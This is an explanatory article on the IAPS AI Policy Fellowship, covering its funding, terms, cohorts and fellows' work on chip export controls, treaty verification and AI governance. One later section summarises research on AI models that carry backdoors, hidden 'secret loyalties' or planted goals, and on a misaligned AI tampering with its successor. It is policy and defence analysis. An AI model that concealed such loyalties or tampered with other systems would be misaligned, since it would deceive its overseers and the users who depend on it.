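# The IAPS AI Policy Fellowship

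## What is the fellowship, who runs it and what does it offer?

The IAPS AI Policy Fellowship is a paid program of about three months that trains people for careers in AI policy, which covers the laws, standards, international agreements and government practices that affect how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works mainly on United States policy, runs the fellowship. Each round begins with two weeks in Washington, D.C. Each fellow then works on a policy project under a mentor, an expert from IAPS's staff or a partner organization. Rounds took place in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and a fourth will run from 22 February to 14 May 2027.

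Nearly all the information about the program's terms comes from IAPS's own announcements or job boards' copies of them. This hardly matters for pay and dates, since an employer has every reason to state its offer correctly. It matters more for the application numbers, which no independent source confirms.

### The think tank behind it

IAPS grew out of Rethink Priorities, a California research organization that Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis founded in 2018 and that also works on animal welfare and global health. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* announced the launch and said IAPS's mission was to reduce risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. IAPS planned to train people before it had a fellowship. Its own, fuller launch statement, also titled *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, listed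 two aims, research and "strengthening coordination and talent pipelines."

One of the three original teams worked on compute governance, and the fellowship has covered the subject ever since. Compute governance is policy that acts on the chips and data centers supplying the processing power, or "compute", that AI needs. Chips suit this purpose because they are physical goods that only a few companies can make, whereas software is easy to copy. The best-known instrument is the export control, a government limit on selling goods abroad. The United States has used export controls since 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. IAPS's researchers study what these limits achieve and how to enforce them, for instance through hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip that help enforce or verify rules on its use. One such mechanism,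 location verification, would let a manufacturer or a government check which country a chip is in.

Fellows also often encounter "verification" in a wider sense, meaning any way for one party to check that another is keeping to an agreement or rule on AI. Rival governments have little reason to accept limits on their own AI projects if they cannot tell whether the other side is complying, so much of the work concerns international agreements that do not exist yet.

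Of the other two original teams, one worked on AI regulation and the other on international governance and China. IAPS has since regrouped its research into frontier security (AI-related threats to national defense and security, including cyberattacks), compute policy, and international strategy, according to IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*. The framing has changed more than the topics, which overlap heavily with the old ones. The launch statement began with risk, whereas the 2025 call for fellows, which survives as a copy in NGOBOX's *Applications Invited for IAPS AI Policy Fellowship 2025*, began with American leadership in AI and its importance for national security. A likely reason is the policy shift toward innovation and infrastructure that IAPS (2025) described in its review of that year. IAPS left the line about American leadership out of its announcement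 for 2027.

Legally, IAPS has been a project of Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that lets a project operate under its legal status. According to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, the sponsor receives tax-exempt grants for the project, employs its staff, runs payroll and handles tax and legal compliance, for a fee that typically starts at 14%. It can also employ people abroad through an intermediary company, which probably explains how a small think tank can take on fellows in many countries. The institute answers to Rethink Priorities' board of directors, according to IAPS's *Governance*.

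The sponsorship was still the published arrangement in April 2026 but may have ended since. Davis, now sole chief executive of Rethink Priorities, referred to the "upcoming spin-out" of IAPS in his account of 2025. Rethink Priorities' *Benefits and Perks* (2025), a staff benefits sheet from December of that year, still described the organization as legally supporting the institute.

Jenny Marron, who worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department, is IAPS's executive director. Wildeford became chief strategy officer when she took over, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. Renan Araujo, who leads the fellowship, became director of programs in the same reshuffle.

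### Who pays for it

The institute relies on philanthropy, and the largest documented share comes from grants recommended by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and funded by the foundation Good Ventures. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024) lists the earliest of these, $3,011,895 awarded in January 2024. (Open Philanthropy first put the amount at $2,916,898; Good Ventures updated it in July.) Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended a further $828,049 in April 2024. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) lists $11,510,081 over two years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2025. The three grants total about $15.35 million. Open Philanthropy (2024) also recommended $2.1 million to Rethink Priorities for a group of programs that included IAPS, without stating how much was for each.

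None of this money was earmarked for the fellowship. The 2025 grant was for general support, and the two direct grants of 2024 were for salaries and operating costs "including researcher development", which could include a training program but doesn't have to. The cost of a round is therefore not on record, but the stipends give a lower bound for the next one. If IAPS fills 45 full-time places in 2027, it will spend at least $810,000 (45 times $18,000), before travel and coaching. If the 2025 grant covers two years from April 2025, it will end in April 2027, in the middle of that round.

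IAPS accepts no funding from for-profit organizations, or any that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. This policy excludes the AI developers and chipmakers whose business it researches. IAPS says its funding comes "solely" from non-profit philanthropic organizations and individual donors. However, Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2026), an entry in an online aggregator, lists "allied governments" among the funders that IAPS disclosed. Government funding would not break the rule against for-profit money, but it would contradict "solely", and an aggregator's entry is not enough evidence to decide which description is current.

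### From application to final presentation

Applications for the 2027 fellowship have closed. They were open by 8 September 2026, when Chishti (2026) advertised them in *IAPS AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, on a website for scholarships and internships. In *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, IAPS promised first replies by mid-October. Applicants who passed that stage had a written task and a short pre-recorded interview, and those who got further had a live interview in November. IAPS planned to finalise the list of fellows by early December.

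IAPS looks first for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI. Applicants do not need technical expertise or policy experience, although time in government, particularly in the United States, counts strongly in their favor. Skill in research and writing does too, but IAPS no longer considers it essential because some placements involve little of either.

According to Net Impact's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) AI Policy Fellowship*, a copy of the 2024 call, IAPS judged first-round applications mainly on anonymized answers to set questions. It asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the answers and not to send cover letters or photographs, and it turned down requests to meet the people doing the hiring. The 2027 announcement includes no promise of anonymity, and a recorded interview at the second stage would end it anyway.

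IAPS counted over 5,600 applicants for the 2025 round and chose 29, or about one in 190. Its job advertisement from the same year, *(Senior) Programs Associate*, gives the similar figure of "nearly 6,000 applicants for 30 fellowship slots". The ratio is probably better evidence of demand than of the standard of those who get in, because a program that is open to any profession and to most countries, and that job boards advertise around the world, will draw many people who stand little chance.

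Selected fellows tell IAPS which projects and mentors they prefer, and IAPS looks for a match among its researchers and outside contacts. The mentor makes the final decision. Mentors in 2026 included Onni Aarne, who leads IAPS's research on compute policy, and Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American policy research organization, who supervises work on verification. Another mentor was Caroline Jeanmaire, who runs the Washington work of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit.

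From 2027 the fellowship has two tracks. On the Research Track, a fellow settles on a question with the supervisor in the first weeks, then takes main responsibility for the analysis and writing, aiming to produce publishable work. The Applied Track is for hands-on work that changes with events. Earlier fellows have run policy workshops, helped assess grant applications and worked on memos with others. IAPS recommends the Applied Track to people from neighboring fields, such as government, event organizing or grantmaking, who want to use their professional skills to gain AI policy experience, and to researchers who want to become practitioners. Applicants who are unsure can name both tracks and let IAPS choose. Fellows already did practical work before the tracks existed. The 2026 call, preserved as Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Policy Fellowship*, listed past projects that included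 an international conference with 200 attendees and a track II event (talks between people from different countries who do not formally represent their governments).

All fellows then travel to Washington for the two-week residency, from 22 February to 5 March, with financial support from IAPS for travel and accommodation. They meet their mentors, train on AI systems and policy problems, refine their project plans, and attend roundtables and briefings. Someone with a very good reason can start a few weeks late, but would miss some or all of the residency.

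Ten weeks of project work follow. Each week, fellows meet with their mentor and, separately, with an IAPS manager. A fellowship coordinator also coaches them one-on-one each week on career plans, project management and productivity, rather than the substance of their research. Fellows can get comments on unfinished work at another weekly session. In the last week, everyone presents a project.

Fellows can apply during the program for an extension, and IAPS reports that more than half of the previous cohort stayed for another 4 to 12 weeks. A 12-week extension is longer than the ten weeks of project work in the standard program. Many fellows therefore had more than the standard three months to produce their work.

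### Where fellows can work

After the residency, fellows in the 2027 round can stay in Washington, work from IAPS's London office or work remotely. Those in Washington get a desk, daily lunch, regular events and the company of other fellows. IAPS says that fellows who chose Washington found the relationships they built there among the most valuable parts of the program. London has office space but fewer organized activities.

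IAPS cannot sponsor work visas for the United States or the United Kingdom, so the Washington option is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States for the whole period. Others can take part from home, wherever IAPS can legally hire, but they must still attend the opening two-week residency. IAPS supplies an invitation letter for the residency, and fellows must obtain the visa themselves. In 2024 IAPS was willing to consider "certain exceptional candidates" who could not travel to Washington at all.

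### How the terms have changed

The table compares the four rounds. It shows the number of places IAPS planned, and the actual cohorts differed slightly. In 2024, for example, IAPS planned for ten fellows and had twelve.

| Round | Dates | Places planned | Stipend | Grades | Locations after the residency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 July – 11 October (14 weeks) | 10 | $15,000 | One | Remote |
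| 2025 | 1 September – 21 November (12 weeks) | 30 | $15,000 or $22,000 | Fellow, Senior Fellow | D.C. or remote |
| 2026 | 1 June – 21 August (12 weeks) | About 30 | $15,000 or $22,000 | Fellow, Senior Fellow | D.C. or remote |
| 2027 | 22 February – 14 May (12 weeks) | Up to 45 | $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 in D.C. or London | Fellow, Senior Fellow | D.C., London or remote |

Weekly pay has risen faster than total pay because the program became shorter. Fellows received $15,000 for 14 weeks in 2024, or about $1,070 a week, and the same amount for 12 weeks in 2025 and 2026, or $1,250 a week. In 2027 they will receive $1,500 a week, 40% more than in the first round, and a $3,000 supplement raises this to $1,750 for fellows in Washington or London. Senior Fellows' pay rose less, from about $1,830 a week to $2,000, so the gap between the two grades has narrowed. A Fellow in Washington will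 receive $21,000 in total, the same amount that GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, a similar program, pays for three months. Fellows in 2027 also get access to healthcare benefits and $500 for professional development. A few exceptional candidates can do the fellowship part-time for a proportionate stipend.

In 2025, IAPS added a second grade, Senior Fellow, for people with longer careers. Their experience does not have to be in AI. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a US Marine Corps pilot as a Senior Fellow, and a participant with a master's degree in computer science who has worked as an AI engineer at Intel as a Fellow.

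Even before IAPS added the second grade, the fellowship was never only for people at the start of their careers. According to Net Impact, IAPS opened the 2024 round to "all levels of experience" and expected the strongest candidates to be early- or mid-career professionals with some work experience. The second grade changed what IAPS offered more experienced fellows. In 2024, someone with fifteen years in government would have received the same $15,000 as a recent graduate.

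The number of planned places rose from 10 to 30 and then to a maximum of 45 for 2027, though IAPS says the final number will depend on the quality of the applicants. A job advertisement with a deadline in March 2026, also titled IAPS's *(Senior) Programs Associate*, described a different plan, with two cohorts a year of about 30 fellows each. The rounds have moved closer together, with almost fourteen months between the first two starting dates and fewer than nine between June 2026 and February 2027, but they are still less frequent than two a year. A full cohort of 45 would also mean 45 coaching sessions a week, a heavy load for a small team. In March 2026 IAPS was looking for one or two people to join Araujo and the programs manager, Arushi Gupta.

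It is less clear how much freedom fellows have over their projects, because IAPS has described it differently almost every year. Under the 2024 terms, fellows would "work on the supervisor's agenda", which meant research assistance, summarizing policy ideas for officials and co-writing papers. For 2025, IAPS promised projects "set in partnership with each fellow". The 2026 call, as copied by Effective Altruism New Zealand, offered the most freedom, with "an independent AI policy project" under a mentor's guidance. But a short notice for the same round on a Rutgers University jobs site invited people to work with an expert on the expert's own "portfolio of work".

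The 2027 terms are closer to the program's original ones. IAPS now says that it typically places fellows in their supervisor's existing line of work and will accept only a limited number of independent proposals, from people with an especially strong idea and the skills to carry it out. Research Track fellows do have the main responsibility for their analysis, within a question agreed with their supervisor. Practice has probably varied less than the wording, since mentors can refuse a fellow and so have always had a strong influence on the topic. An applicant who arrives with a finished research plan will probably have to change it.

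## Who were the twelve fellows of 2024, and what did they produce?

The first cohort included people with long government careers and people new to policy. Christian Chung had spent more than ten years as a foreign affairs analyst for the US government, while Tao Burga had just finished a bachelor's degree. Others came from engineering, consulting and the United Nations.

Most public information about their work comes from IAPS's report on the cohort, which has a short entry on each fellow. IAPS credits three of the twelve with a published piece. Three more contributed to the work of The Future Society, the nonprofit that also supplies mentors. For the other six, IAPS describes a project but names no publication. According to Net Impact's copy of the 2024 call, IAPS does nonpublic as well as public work, so these six may well have finished their projects, but outsiders cannot judge the quality.

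| Fellow | Background | Subject | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao Burga | Recent graduate, Brown University | On-chip mechanisms | Published paper |
| Romeo Dean | Master's student in computer science, Harvard | Monitoring of rival states' AI development | None named |
| Christian Chung | US government analyst; doctoral student, Princeton | Treaty monitoring; federal AI purchasing | None named |
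| Vinay Hiremath | Software engineer | Auditing of AI use | None named |
| Christopher Covino | Cybersecurity advisor, US government; formerly Los Angeles mayor's office | Self-regulation by AI developers | Published article |
| Jamie Bernardi | Co-founder of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI | Early access for cyber defenders | None named |
| Rida Fayyaz | Technical project manager, including at Tesla and Apple | Safeguards for AI agents | None named |
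| Sumaya Nur Adan | AI risk advisor, UK government | Network of AI Safety Institutes | Published commentary |
| Ulysse Richard | Consultant, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | Confidence-building measures | None named |
| Amin Oueslati | Consultant on government digital strategy, McKinsey | EU Code of Practice | Input to The Future Society's work |
| Jonathan Schmidt | Former researcher, Center for Democracy and Technology | EU Code of Practice | Input to The Future Society's work |
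| Tereza Zoumpalova | Economic policy graduate; former intern, European Parliament and OECD | Paris AI Action Summit | Input to The Future Society's work |

### Chips and verification

Burga wrote *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* with Tim Fist and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS published it on 11 December 2024, two months after the fellowship ended. The paper examines whether hardware-enabled mechanisms could do some of the things that US export controls do badly.

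The three authors thought the controls were hard to enforce. Exporters check buyers against a government list of banned organizations, but a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators can take years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The controls also cover harmless buyers along with dangerous ones, because US officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds a chip after export. And because chips and algorithms keep improving, developers need less hardware each year to reach a given capability, so the restrictions have to keep widening to have the same effect.

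The paper's main examples of a better tool are these:

- **Location verification.** A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal makes the trip twice and cannot travel faster than light. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a chip can look farther away than it is but not nearer, provided nobody else can fake its replies. CNAS cites an estimate that a software-only version would take less than $1 million to implement.
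- **Bandwidth bottlenecking.** The chip can exchange data at high speed with only a limited number of others. A buyer can still use it for most purposes, but cannot link up the very large clusters that train frontier models.
- **Offline licensing.** The chip uses up a license as it computes, and slows down or stops when the license runs out.

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri wanted the US government to fund research on such mechanisms and to develop common security standards for AI hardware. Their most concrete proposal was that, for exports to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, the Commerce Department should normally approve licenses for chips with secure location verification and normally refuse them for chips without it. This would give chipmakers a commercial reason to develop the feature.

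The main difficulty, which the paper concedes, is physical tampering. Commercial chip security does not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, such as a government that buys smuggled chips. The Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door to users' private data, is also a discouraging precedent. For these reasons the paper recommends more research instead of any particular design, and says that some of its favored mechanisms might prove ineffective or counterproductive.

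Much of the paper's technical analysis summarizes *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report CNAS (2024) had published that January. That report, which Fist wrote with Caleb Withers and IAPS's Onni Aarne, had already proposed licenses that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically. Burga and his co-authors mainly added the policy advice. They hoped the mechanisms would help enforce the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

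The acknowledgments thank Adan, Bernardi, Chung and Covino for comments, so fellows were reading each other's drafts. IAPS also credits Burga with a literature review on comparisons between AI and nuclear technology and what they imply for compute governance.

IAPS's summary is the only available source on the other verification projects. Dean and Chung worked together on ways to detect breaches of international AI treaties and on the geopolitical effects of such monitoring. Dean focused on how far the major powers can follow each other's progress in AI. This matters for treaty design because states that can already see a rival's large projects from outside need fewer inspections. IAPS does not report what Dean concluded.

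Hiremath designed a framework for auditing how people use AI. An outside auditor needs enough information to check what a system is doing, but its users want to keep their data private. Burga's paper deals with the same conflict in hardware. It suggests metering, in which a chip keeps a tamper-resistant count of its operations so its owner can prove how much computing a job took without revealing the code or data.

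### US policy and security

Covino's article is shorter than Burga's paper and more directly political. *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, published in the online journal of the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues for regulating AI developers the way the United States regulates its electricity grid.

Covino argued that American policy put its obligations on the wrong companies. A Senate roadmap of May 2024 encouraged rules for organizations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, but no comparable rules for those that build it. He likened this to regulating drivers and not carmakers. He also cited a recent faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which had led Delta to cancel flights. Delta faced investigations and lawsuits, but he expected CrowdStrike to escape legal liability.

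Covino proposed dividing responsibility for AI standards between an industry association and a government body, as the United States does for its electric grid. After the 2003 blackouts in the northeastern states, Congress turned to an existing industry association, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, to write and enforce reliability standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a government body, approves the standards and can request new ones. Covino suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, could become the standards body for AI.

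He preferred self-regulation to a conventional regulator largely because he thought Congress might pass it. California's SB 1047 would originally have created a state division to set and enforce standards for AI developers. The AI industry opposed it, and he expected Republicans to block anything similar in Congress. But Republicans had sponsored a bill, supported by the water industry, to have a non-government body set cybersecurity standards for water utilities.

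Covino accepted that companies that police themselves may write lax standards or gain too much influence over their overseer, so he wanted a technically competent agency in charge and a voice for civil society. He also admitted that technology giants have far more power over legislators than small water utilities do, and that the grid's system took decades to develop. Competitors who agree on common rules can also break antitrust law, a problem he did not raise. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on this kind of self-regulation, treats antitrust as the central legal limit.

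The Frontier Model Forum would also need to change more than the article implies. The forum has no statutory authority, mandatory membership or government oversight, according to an analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. A trade association needs these features to become a regulator.

Two years later, Google, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent back some version of the idea, Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. By August 2026 such a proposal was reportedly under review at the White House, according to Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Lawfare Daily*. The usual model, however, is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision.

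Thomas gives a good reason to prefer the financial version. The energy commission can order the grid body to propose a standard on a specific matter but cannot penalize an inadequate response, whereas the securities commission can rewrite its industry body's rules itself. Covino proposed the idea before it caught on, but he chose the model with weaker supervision, even though he had said the idea needed strong supervision to work. Nothing suggests that his article started the current debate, which Thomas dates to his own proposal in April 2026.

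According to IAPS, Covino also developed recommendations for the Department of Homeland Security's AI safety board, a draft federal guide to preventing the misuse of powerful models (NIST AI 800-1), and a Senate bill called the Secure AI Act. IAPS does not say what he recommended or whether anyone adopted it.

Bernardi's project examined agreements for AI developers to give defense agencies early access to new models. A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so early access gives defenders time to fix the flaws before attackers have an equivalent tool. Developers have since put the general idea into practice. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* describes initiatives that give key defenders frontier models, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers early access to governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications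 services.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that defenders will waste the head start they get from early access unless someone also sorts through the findings, makes them usable and distributes them. Bernardi's frameworks may have dealt with this, but nobody can compare them with what the companies did because no version has been published.

Two other projects in this area also appear only in IAPS's summary. Besides his work with Dean, Chung developed frameworks for secure federal AI purchasing, building on guidelines from the White House budget office. Fayyaz studied AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and classified safeguards for them.

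### International and European policy

AI Safety Institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Several governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to connect their institutes in an international network, and ten members launched it in San Francisco that November. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

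Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* shortly before the network launched, when it had no secretariat and no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions. They considered what the network should work on and who should belong. They suggested choosing topics that were urgent, suited to the institutes' technical skills, and better handled together than separately. They recommended three such topics: sharing information, improving safety tests, and agreeing on what a company's safety framework should contain. Such a framework sets out the precautions a developer will take as its models become more capable.

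They proposed tiered membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes. Countries at an earlier stage would be associates, who could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and international organizations could be observers. A small secretariat would have permanent representatives from the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three rotating seats.

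The tiers were partly a way to handle China, since it develops advanced AI but the United States was reluctant to admit it. China could join as an associate, or individual Chinese scientists and research centers could take part as observers. AI companies would also be observers, but only in selected working groups, to limit their influence.

Adan and colleagues advised against closer cooperation in one area, testing models before release. They thought the network should not try to extend to all its members the access that some companies already give particular institutes. The information is commercially and militarily sensitive, some members have weaker cybersecurity, and the network cannot make companies comply. This is probably the most useful part of the piece, because it identifies a limit that more members and more money would not remove.

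Any effect on the network itself is hard to find. Its four official priorities include research and testing, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Adan also emphasized safety tests, but testing was already the institutes' main work, and the members had named it in Seoul as an area for cooperation. Other organizations also gave advice before the meeting, including The Future Society and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, a sign of how quickly the politics behind the proposal changed.

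Richard mapped the confidence-building measures that rival governments could realistically agree on and carry out to make AI development more predictable. The term comes from arms control, where it covers steps such as hotlines and advance notice of military exercises, which reduce the risk that one side will misread the other.

The fellows at The Future Society joined processes that were already under way. Oueslati and Schmidt worked on the EU Code of Practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose AI models can meet their obligations under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding and the EU's AI Office enforces it, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* notes. Working groups discussed successive drafts before the final version came out in July 2025.

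Oueslati led The Future Society's contribution to two of these groups, one on identifying and assessing risks and the other on reducing them. Schmidt analyzed the drafts, focusing on developers' duties to monitor a model after its release. Many organizations commented on the Code, so it would be hard to trace any passage in the final text to Oueslati or Schmidt.

Zoumpalova, supervised by Caroline Jeanmaire, led a public consultation that gathered civil society's views ahead of the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. The summit continued a series of government meetings that began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on safety. Kore and Dhawan write in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that France and other participants appeared to have moved away from that focus by the time of the Paris summit. IAPS's account of the consultation describes Zoumpalova's role but not what the respondents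 asked for or whether the organizers acted on it.

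## Who took part in 2025 and 2026, and what did they produce?

The 2025 cohort had 29 people, more than twice as many as the first, and the 2026 roster lists 28. There were ten Senior Fellows in 2026, up from probably five in 2025. The figure of five comes from Longterm Wiki (2026), where an automated check counted the names on IAPS's web page.

The biographies that IAPS published for 2026 describe fellows at almost every stage of a career. Randy Chang was a second-year undergraduate in mathematics and political science at the University of North Carolina, and Maximus Rafla was studying computer science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Yvette Bourcicot had been Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the Army and had led teams that wrote personnel policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians. Gabriela Ramos, a former Assistant Director-General of UNESCO, had led its work on a global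 agreement on AI ethics that 194 countries adopted.

The mix of professions has changed less than these names suggest. Eleven of the 28 had careers in government, the armed forces, diplomacy, international organizations or elected politics, compared with four of the 12 in 2024. But nine of those eleven were Senior Fellows, several with at least twenty years of experience. Three members of the 2026 cohort had served in the US armed forces, including Kevin Cutright, a retired Army officer who taught philosophy at West Point. IAPS mentions no military service in its biographies of the 2024 fellows, none of whom were undergraduates.

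Some of the 2026 fellows already had jobs in the field. Ben Carroll works on national security policy at the UK AI Security Institute, and Jack He helped set up the Australian equivalent. For people like them, the program was probably closer to a secondment than to the career change described in the notice on the Rutgers jobs site, which invited "professionals looking to pivot into AI policy".

### Dave Banerjee's report on AI integrity

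The 2025 cohort's most widely used work is a report that Dave Banerjee wrote with Onni Aarne. It came out in early 2026, after Banerjee had joined IAPS's staff, so he may have done part of the work after the fellowship.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized changes that could affect how an AI system behaves. They took the term from information security, where specialists distinguish it from confidentiality (keeping information secret) and availability (keeping a service running). Companies protect availability on their own because they lose money when a service goes down. RAND had already written a framework for confidentiality, which covers the theft of models. Banerjee and Aarne thought integrity lacked a comparable framework and wanted to start filling that gap.

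Integrity is harder to protect in AI than in ordinary software. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so a reviewer can look for changed lines. An AI model learns its behavior from enormous amounts of data, so tampering may be harder to find.

Some attackers might only want to make a model worse at its job, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage. Routine performance tests should usually catch that. They worry more about subversion, where the model itself works for the attacker, and they describe three kinds:

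- **Systematic ideological bias.** The model consistently favors a political line, such as that of the Chinese Communist Party. Testers can find this by asking it enough political questions, so Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least serious kind. They do expect trouble over who decides what counts as neutral.
- **Basic backdoors.** The model behaves normally until it meets a particular cue, so it can pass its tests and misbehave later. In 2025 a security researcher working alone planted a backdoor in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
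- **Sophisticated secret loyalties.** The model looks for ways to advance somebody's interests in any situation, without needing a cue, and hides what it is doing. Banerjee and Aarne thought this the gravest long-term threat, but believed that the models of the time were not yet capable of it.

Whether that last judgement still holds depends partly on how "secret loyalty" is defined. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes working examples in openly available models. Auditors could not detect them by questioning the model alone. The paper counts any undisclosed service to a particular person or group as a secret loyalty, however simple, whereas the IAPS report reserved the term for models that scheme on their own initiative. Banerjee has since moved toward the broader definition. In *How much should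 we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026), he grades such loyalties partly by the range of conditions that trigger them, so the difference between a backdoor and a loyalty is a matter of degree. He also argues that defenders have structural advantages.

The report ranks states as the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist groups. Among insiders, it focuses particularly on AI companies' executives, because they can override security controls and influence internal reviews. A misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, might also tamper with its successor.

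Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining four defenses, because each is weak alone: securing the developer's systems, checking the training data, examining the finished model and monitoring it in use. For example, training sets are so large that even an excellent filter will miss some tampered material. Monitoring is the fallback when nobody can prove that a model is clean.

#### What they want the government to do

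Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies will pay for enough of this themselves, or that a company can defend itself against a foreign intelligence service without help. So they make four proposals to the US government.

The most demanding of the four proposals is a program of red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to get into AI companies' networks, while private security firms would test whether someone with access could subvert a model. The precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 military exercise that exposed poor defenses and helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. From the third year, participation could become compulsory for frontier developers that have large federal contracts or count as critical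 infrastructure. A compulsory program is hard to reconcile with the report's conclusion, which presents the proposals as placing no regulatory burden on industry.

Banerjee and Aarne also want voluntary security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with three levels of protection against increasingly strong attackers. The weakest group has about ten people and up to $1 million, and the strongest has 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. Only the lowest level could be ready soon, since defenses against better-funded attackers need more research. Under another proposal, three new programs at agencies such as DARPA, which funds high-risk military research, would do part of that work. The programs would cover detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and getting useful work out of models that nobody fully trusts. To attract AI specialists who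 will not move east or leave their jobs, the agencies would open an office in the San Francisco Bay Area and offer part-time posts.

The remaining proposal was already close to government policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure such as finance and water. Banerjee and Aarne wanted the companies that build frontier AI to take part too. They also asked for explicit antitrust protection for competitors that tell each other about attacks on their models.

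The center was still in development in February 2026, and officials wanted to avoid duplicating something companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July the White House announced a group that does include AI developers, alongside providers of essential services, as Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported. The group deals with flaws that AI finds in other software, whereas Banerjee and Aarne were concerned with tampering with the AI itself, so it meets their proposal only in part.

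#### Who has used the report

Two right-leaning think tanks have drawn on the report, and they disagree about who should do the checking. One is the America First Policy Institute, which supports President Trump's agenda. Its director of AI policy, Yusuf Mahmood, cited the report four times, each time about the threat, in his 16 April testimony to a House committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). He then proposed voluntary red-team exercises led by the National Security Agency, much like those in the IAPS report, but did not credit it for the idea.

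A month later, Mahmood (2026) cited the report again in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* and argued that fear of tampering was slowing the government's adoption of AI agents. His remedies included voluntary standards and guidance that companies may share threat intelligence without violating antitrust law. These also resemble the IAPS proposals, but that is weak evidence of influence because others were already discussing the problem. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, had published an article on AI "sleeper agents" in August 2025.

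A commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) made more original use of the report. In *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman start from the three kinds of subversion and consider what would happen if the US government benefited. They point out that the only agencies in a position to examine frontier models for hidden loyalties belong to the executive branch. Those agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to an AI company, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president or to themselves.

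The executive branch also has considerable power over the developers. It awards their defense contracts (four companies signed agreements in 2025 worth up to $200 million each), controls export licenses for chips and enforces antitrust law. A company that depends on the government's goodwill might bias its model without being asked, because it can guess what would please officials. Dillingham and colleagues therefore want Congress to establish its own team of evaluators. One version of the commentary suggests housing the team in the Government Accountability Office, and another suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, a defunct congressional agency.

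This is a fair objection to the IAPS report. Banerjee and Aarne warn of "domestic capture" and call for independent oversight of bias in the models that the government buys, but their four proposals rely on executive agencies. Mahmood would give those agencies more of the work. As FAI's stopgap until Congress acts, Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to test the commercial models that officials use. This plan has a weakness too, because outside researchers usually lack a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and training data. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had both.

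### Raghav Akula on high-bandwidth memory

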